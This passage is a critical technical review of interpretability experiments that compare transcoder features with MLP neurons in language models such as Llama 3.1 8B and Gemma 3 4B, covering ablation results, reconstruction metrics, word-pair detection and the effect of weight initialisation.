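The initial weights may explain why so many TopK features fail to recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the random initial weights of two transcoders with 262,000 features and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. The encoders of neuron features had become nearly perpendicular to their starting directions. The encoders of the other features still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions, and some had hardly moved.

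A cosine of 0.48 means that about 23% of the encoder's squared length still lies along a randomly chosen direction. If training has not determined eᵢ, part of every connection eᵢ · dⱼ in a circuit comes from the random initialisation, even though the connection is the same for every prompt.

Neuron features are active more often and so receive more training updates, but this does not fully explain the difference. The difference again depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started from weights of the same scale, most features in use had moved far from their starting weights, whether or not they resembled neurons.

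Initialising the encoders at neuron directions raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Quite different encoders can therefore reach the same reconstruction loss. The result also means that a feature's similarity to a neuron can come from initialisation rather than training, a problem that Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge in their definition.

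### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Interventions give more direct evidence of what transcoder features and neurons do. Earlier researchers traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional subspace of the layer's output. When Shabalin and Piotrowski zeroed these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 23.6%.

They then took a transcoder with 131,072 features and selected the 87 whose decoder vectors had at least 40% of their length in that subspace. Of these, 63 closely matched the output vector of one of the 28 neurons. The other 24 were less similar. Subtracting the features' contributions from the layer's output gave these results:

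| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less similar features | no noticeable change |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to the neuron features, but that figure is for all 87 features. The closely matching features clearly matter, since reversing their contributions instead of removing them lowered accuracy to 43.7%. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, because even subtracting four times their contribution had no effect on its own.

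The last row makes that conclusion hard to accept, because removing the other 24 features after the 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points. The first removal may leave many right answers only barely ahead of the wrong ones, so that a small additional loss changes the model's answer. The two groups' effects do not simply add up, and testing the smaller group alone misses most of its importance.

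The selection method also favours features that copy neurons. The 28 neurons write to the 16-dimensional subspace, so a search for features that write there is likely to find copies of them. Ranking all transcoder features by their effect on the model's answers would be a fairer test.

The results for a second case, line breaks, are similarly mixed. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features for a token's position within a line followed the response of a single neuron. Under a looser definition of position features, only 27 of 142 across all layers were neuron features.

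### Lower KL from a worse reconstruction

With a trained correction, the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B have a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU. The correction multiplies the pruned output y by a matrix and adds a bias:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

Since y is W_down times the pruned activations, multiplying y by W_recon is equivalent to replacing each neuron's output vector with W_recon times that vector. In Gemma 3 4B, W_recon has about 6.6 million entries per layer. The input side still consists of the model's own neurons, but the output side is now partly learned.

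Across the models Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, transcoders had an FVU between that of neurons with the matrix alone and that of neurons with the matrix and a skip connection, but a substantially higher KL divergence than either. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because only the neurons' corrections were trained on KL, the measure on which the neurons do better. A transcoder whose decoder was given the same additional training might match or even outperform the neurons. Training all the layers together could also let a correction in one layer compensate for an error in another, which would lower KL without making either layer's description more accurate.

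A separate experiment shows more clearly that reconstruction can improve without recovering the layer's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs to copy layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons. A copy with the same number of neurons had an FVU of 0.023 and closely reproduced 73% of the originals, although it could in principle have reproduced them all. A copy with 1,280 neurons still reconstructed the output fairly well, with an FVU of 0.152, but it closely reproduced only 0.9% of the original neurons out of a possible 12.5%. It must therefore produce most of the same output in a different way.

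### Word pairs that no single neuron detects

Transcoder features are clearly better than the layer's own neurons at detecting specific combinations of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and looked for units in the first six layers that detect them. The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other, so a unit that detected only a single word could not reliably tell them from the pairs.

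In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron for each pair had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.988 for the best transcoder feature. With eight units per pair, neurons scored almost as high as transcoder features (0.991 and 0.996). So the neurons carry the information, but several are needed to read it.

The difference is larger in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the right word pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in none for neurons. A neuron can therefore help to distinguish a word pair while responding mainly to something else.

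The same limit applies to a broader test of 113 tasks about properties such as sentiment, language and topic. In all eight models, the best single neuron scored higher than the best transcoder feature, by 0.01 to 0.07 in average AUC. This shows that neurons are useful for detecting these properties, but not that they represent them.

The transcoder's advantage on word pairs depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the right pair for 21.7% of pairs with a TopK transcoder that used nested Matryoshka training, 2.6% with a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6% with neurons. The two transcoders had similar AUCs.

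Having more units probably also helps. The Gemma transcoder has 262,000 features, compared with 20,480 sign-split neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer than the dense models, the neurons in the routed experts matched 20.1% of word pairs. Transcoders may therefore offer less of an advantage over neurons in such models unless they are much wider. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out most current transcoders for mixture-of-experts models.

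Some transcoders also produce more complete circuits than neurons do. With 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. A higher score means that more of the influence on the output can be traced to the input without passing through errors. Neuron graphs can still help researchers find useful targets for intervention. Shabalin and Piotrowski used one to find 41 neurons related to apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B. Reversing and strengthening those neurons' output weights lowered the share of conversations with strongly frustrated replies from 66% to 31%, without changing scores on two general benchmarks.

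The translation of the Russian word for "red" shows how a transcoder can improve on neurons without ignoring them. One of the three active neurons in Gemma 3 4B responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The decoder of one of them is approximately

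0.68 × (red and transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + two smaller terms

where each bracket stands for a neuron's output vector. This combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. When that neuron is active, the feature picks out the cases that concern "red" and leaves out those that concern "transparent".

Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such features or only the transcoder does. One could test this by changing the three neurons together, in the proportions given by the feature, and checking whether later layers respond more than they do to equally large changes in other proportions.
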